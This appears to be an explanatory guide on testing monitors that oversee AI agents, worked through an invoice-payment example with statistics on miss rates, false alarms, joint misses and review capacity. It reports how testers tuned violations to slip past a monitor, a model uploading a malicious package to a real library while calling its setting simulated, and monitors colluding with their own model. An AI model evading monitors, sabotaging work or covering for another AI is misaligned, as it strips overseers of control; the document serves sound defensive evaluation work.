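*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores each monitor on its miss rate, the share of violations it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate, the share of compliant actions it flags. The benchmark pairs each of its 1,505 violations with a compliant response to the same kind of task. Pairing helps expose a monitor that reacts to the subject of the task rather than the agent's conduct, since it will tend to flag both responses. Across most of the 22 models the researchers tested, lower miss rates came with more false alarms.

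The rows from the sixth step give the joint miss rate directly. For the two monitors from the earlier example that find the same cases hard, a test with 1,000 violations might produce these counts:

| | B catches | B misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A catches** | 868 | 32 |
| **A misses** | 32 | 68 |

Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted only 10 joint misses. The company can also use the rows to test any approval rule later without rerunning the monitors.

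### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Many monitors can return a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview compares two versions of its internal monitor. The version that reasons before it answers caught 93% of the harmful side tasks in one benchmark, compared with 70% for the version that doesn't. But it also flagged 1% of internal traffic, up from 0.3%, so part of the gain may come from flagging more of everything.

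To compare monitors fairly, testers set them all to the same false-alarm rate and count the violations each one catches. *RSI Control* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can covertly sabotage AI research, uses a false-alarm rate of 2%. It also reports the AUROC, which is the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The AUROC equals the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant action.

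This average can hide the difference that matters. Take two invented monitors, P and Q, and assume that detection rises in a straight line between the points shown:

| False-alarm rate | P catches | Q catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 30% |
| 10% | 91% | 97% |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Q is better only at settings the company would never use, since a 10% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 10,000 false alarms a month. At a 1% false-alarm rate, P catches three times as many violations as Q.

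### What the alarms look like in a month

Even 1% is a lot when almost every action is compliant. With the invoice agent's 100,000 actions and 100 violations a month, a monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant actions produces 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are real. If v is the share of actions that are violations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

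share of alarms that are real = d × v / (d × v + f × (1 − v))

In a test with equal numbers of violations and ordinary actions, 99% of the alarms would be real, rather than 8%. By the same formula, catching every violation would raise the share of real alarms only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Suppose the company uses two such monitors with a joint miss rate of 6.76%. It catches 93 violations if it acts when either monitor flags an action, and 87 if it acts only when both do. The number of false alarms depends on how often the monitors wrongly flag the same action. Let c be the share of one monitor's false alarms that the other also raises. Acting on either flag then produces 999 × (2 − c) false alarms a month, and requiring both produces 999 × c.

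| Share of false alarms in common (c) | False alarms, either flag | False alarms, both flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1,988 | 10 |
| 20% | 1,798 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,499 | 500 |
| 100% | 999 | 999 |

If an alarm requires flags from both monitors, about 90% of alarms are real when the monitors' false alarms are independent, but only 15% are real when the monitors share half of their false alarms. Independence is as doubtful for false alarms as it is for misses. For example, a legitimate payment to a supplier that has just merged and changed its name looks odd to any monitor. Under the either-flag rule, sharing false alarms reduces their total number, because the second monitor adds fewer new ones.

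If the monitors' false alarms are independent, the either-flag rule catches about 6.5 more violations a month than the both-flags rule but raises 1,978 more false alarms, or about 305 for each extra violation. If a clerk needs five minutes to clear a false alarm, catching each extra violation takes about 25 hours of work. That is worthwhile for a changed bank account but not for a small duplicate payment, so the company could use the either-flag rule only for large payments and new accounts.

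Adding a second monitor can reduce the number of violations found when reviewers don't have time to read every flag. Suppose the monitors review payments after they happen, and the staff can read 1,000 flags a month, picked at random. One monitor raises 1,089 flags, so the staff read most of them and find about 83 violations. Two monitors under the either-flag rule raise about 2,081 flags, so the staff read fewer than half and find about 45 violations. If the monitors instead block flagged payments until someone clears them, violations don't go through while their flags are unread, but legitimate suppliers wait for their money.

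### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the company tests the pair on 300 violations and at least one monitor catches every one of them. If the true joint miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the test supports only the claim that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. The general limit p for a clean test with n violations comes from

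(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Supporting a claim of a 0.1% joint miss rate therefore takes about 3,000 violations with no joint misses. The invoice agent would need two and a half years to commit that many, and the company would have to find them all. When some joint misses occur, the estimate has a lower bound as well as an upper one. The 68 joint misses in 1,000 violations are consistent with a true rate between about 5.2% and 8.4%.

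The violations must also be independent. If staff write ten forgeries and copy each one thirty times with different supplier names, the 300 files may amount to only ten independent cases. If all copies of a forgery succeed or fail together, a test with no joint misses supports only the claim that the joint miss rate is below 26%.

Ordinary actions are easier to collect. With 10,000 of them, the company can measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If two monitors with that rate were independent, it would expect only one shared false alarm, so a count of 20 or 50 would show that they are not. It can't reliably set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate with only 200 ordinary actions, because the threshold would depend on the two highest-scoring actions.

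### Whether a flag reaches a person

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined how AI developers test the monitors that review their internal agents' work after the fact. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring. It concluded that the two companies haven't made enough public for outsiders to judge how effective either one's arrangement is overall.

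GovAI has a different complaint about each. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to report four measurements:

- the share of the agents' output that monitors cover, for each type of use
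- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third measurements mean little otherwise.

Anthropic's risk report shows why the later stages matter. Its second stage removes 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads whole transcripts, and staff review about 50 transcripts a week by hand. When the company added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, four reached the end of the process. With only five cases, the true share that would get through could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In two real incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later stages removed both flags, probably because the filters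 prioritise more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Suppose the invoice company's monitors flag 93% of violations, a filter keeps 80% of those, and a clerk recognises 90% of what is left. Multiplying these rates gives 67%, but this is probably too optimistic, because subtle forgeries are also hard for the filter and the clerk to catch. The company should send planted violations through the whole process and count how many lead to the right decision.

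A separate test should check whether the monitoring covers everything the agent does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR staff member's three-week review at Anthropic, which found that the monitoring missed helper agents' calls entirely. Anthropic fixed that within a day. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, yet its monitors did not run on the security tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A high overall coverage figure can therefore leave out the activity that causes harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. The invoice company can test coverage by sending a harmless test payment through every route the agent could use and checking that each payment gets a verdict.

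### Planted violations and real ones

The way testers produce violations can matter more than the choice of monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used on its own agents. They kept the agent's tasks and the harmful goals the same and varied only how they produced the violations. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of the violations produced with two existing sets of instructions. More elaborate methods raised the miss rate to 23%. The researchers had little success for several weeks before they found three separate ways to get past the monitor, so a team that stopped early would have reported that it caught nearly every violation.

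The violations were tuned against stand-ins such as the open model Qwen, not against the monitor under test. A violation designed to get past one monitor can therefore also get past another from a different developer. This matters for the invoice company, whose second monitor is supposed to catch what a fraudster has learned to get past the first. The company's test should include violations that staff have refined until one monitor misses them, and it should report whether the two monitors together catch them.

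Averages also didn't show the large differences between kinds of violation. With one method, the monitor missed 74% of one kind and none of two others. The overall figure of 23% was also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37%. It came from 100 transcripts, but many of them came from the same tasks, so the interval is about as wide as 40 independent cases would give.

Planted cases can be too easy to catch because they contain traces of the planting. An agent given a secret "side task" may use that phrase in its reasoning, and the monitor may then flag the phrase. Traces can also lead the monitor to let a violation pass, as in some cases where it judged that the agent had imagined an instruction and made an honest mistake.

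Real violations may have features that no tester thought of. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and in its reasoning the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic later ran its monitor on the record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the model's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out. Griffin and colleagues know of no published set of planted violations that includes this kind of reasoning.

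The study used an agent less capable than its monitor, whereas most leading developers have agents more capable than their monitors, and its tasks were limited in realism. So neither 23% nor 0.5% is an estimate of how often the monitor would fail in use. A tester who wants to rely on either number has to explain why the test cases resemble what the agent would do in use. Making the cases harder doesn't solve this problem, because a company that dislikes a high miss rate can dismiss them as unrealistic. When OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly on a test involving sabotaged code, the company acknowledged that the test was in several respects easier than real use, according to IT Brief Australia.

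The invoice company should test its monitors on three kinds of case: its own past frauds, forgeries its auditors make for the test, and violations by the agent in a copy of the payment system. It should report the miss rate for each kind separately. Each kind is imperfect, so the best available evidence is agreement among the three results.

### Testing on the agent's own output

The test cases should come from the agent the company uses. In *RSI Control*, Gemini 3.7 was the hardest agent to catch for every monitor that read the agents' transcripts, while GLM-5.3 and Muse 1.3 were among the easiest. The study also set the false-alarm threshold separately for each agent, using that agent's harmless runs. A threshold set on a terse agent might flag far too much of a verbose agent's work.

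Transcript length also affects how much a monitor catches. On a hard benchmark, Anthropic's reasoning monitor caught 87% of the violations in short transcripts, but 63% after the testers put 200,000 tokens of harmless material in front of them. An invoice agent that works all day in one session will produce long records, so testing the monitor on single payments could overstate how much it catches in a full session.

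### Limits of human labels

A test is only as accurate as the labels on its cases. In the hardest category of their benchmark, Yang and colleagues counted a response as a violation only if two experts independently agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out borderline cases, which a monitor in use also has to judge. The invoice company can keep such cases in a separate group. If its finance director and auditor often disagree about them, the company needs to rewrite the directive before it can fault a monitor for misjudging them.

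Wrong labels also limit how low a joint miss rate the company can measure. If 1% of the "violations" in the test are really legitimate payments, two perfect monitors would pass all of them, and the test would show a joint miss rate of 1%. Someone should therefore re-examine every apparent joint miss by hand. They should also re-examine a sample of the catches, because correcting labels only among the misses can only lower the measured miss rate.

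Live traffic can't replace the test, because people normally look only at flagged actions. Under the either-flag rule, the month's roughly 7 missed violations are among nearly 98,000 actions that neither monitor flagged. A clerk checking those actions at random would have to read about 14,500 to find one violation, which would take about 240 hours at a minute each. A small random sample is still worth reading because it may turn up a kind of violation that nobody planted, but it can't measure the miss rate.

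Testers should also reserve some kinds of violation for testing and not use them to adjust the monitors. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 labelled examples. The misbehaviour in these examples was of known kinds that were relatively easy to construct, and the model improved mostly on similar misbehaviour. Likewise, if staff refine a monitor's instructions using forged invoices, it may get no better at catching split purchases.

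### Retesting after a change

Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring can go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly updates its second-stage filters without measuring how many real violations the new filters miss.

Two monitors can each improve while the pair gets worse. Suppose A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 violations, and 10 get past both. After updates, each misses only 80, but 50 get past both. The company should therefore rerun the joint test whenever any model changes, including the main agent's, and whenever the instructions, serving software, sources or approval rule change. Where a vendor allows it, the company should fix the model version so that updates arrive only when it is ready to test them. Some vendors change models without notice, so it should also rerun the test on a regular schedule.

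If the main agent changes, the company has to produce new cases, because the new agent writes and acts differently. Otherwise it can reuse the old ones and compare results case by case, which makes small changes visible. If joint misses rise from 68 to 78 in 1,000 violations, chance could easily explain the difference between two separate sets of cases. But if the cases are the same, and the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches only 2 that the old one missed, chance is an unlikely explanation. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the company should first run the unchanged monitors twice to see how many verdicts flip. Every retest should also include some new cases, because staff may have gradually fitted the monitors to the old ones.

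### Results that should lead to rejection

The invoice company should reject the arrangement, or rework it and test again, if any of the following is true:

- A test payment goes through on any route without the verdicts that the approval rule requires.
- The upper end of the 95% interval for the joint miss rate is above the limit that the company set in advance.
- The monitors together miss most violations of one serious kind, however good the average is.
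- The second monitor catches no more than the first would alone with a lower threshold and the same number of false alarms.
- The miss rate is acceptable for violations made in one way but not for those made in another, or for the company's real past cases.
- The expected flags would take more hours to review than the staff have.
- Flagged violations get lost before anyone acts on them, or reach a person after the money has gone.
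- Two informed people can't agree which of the test cases are violations.
- A monitor reports clearly fewer violations when the agent runs on its own model, in the tests for collusion.
- Someone has changed a model, its instructions or a source since the test.
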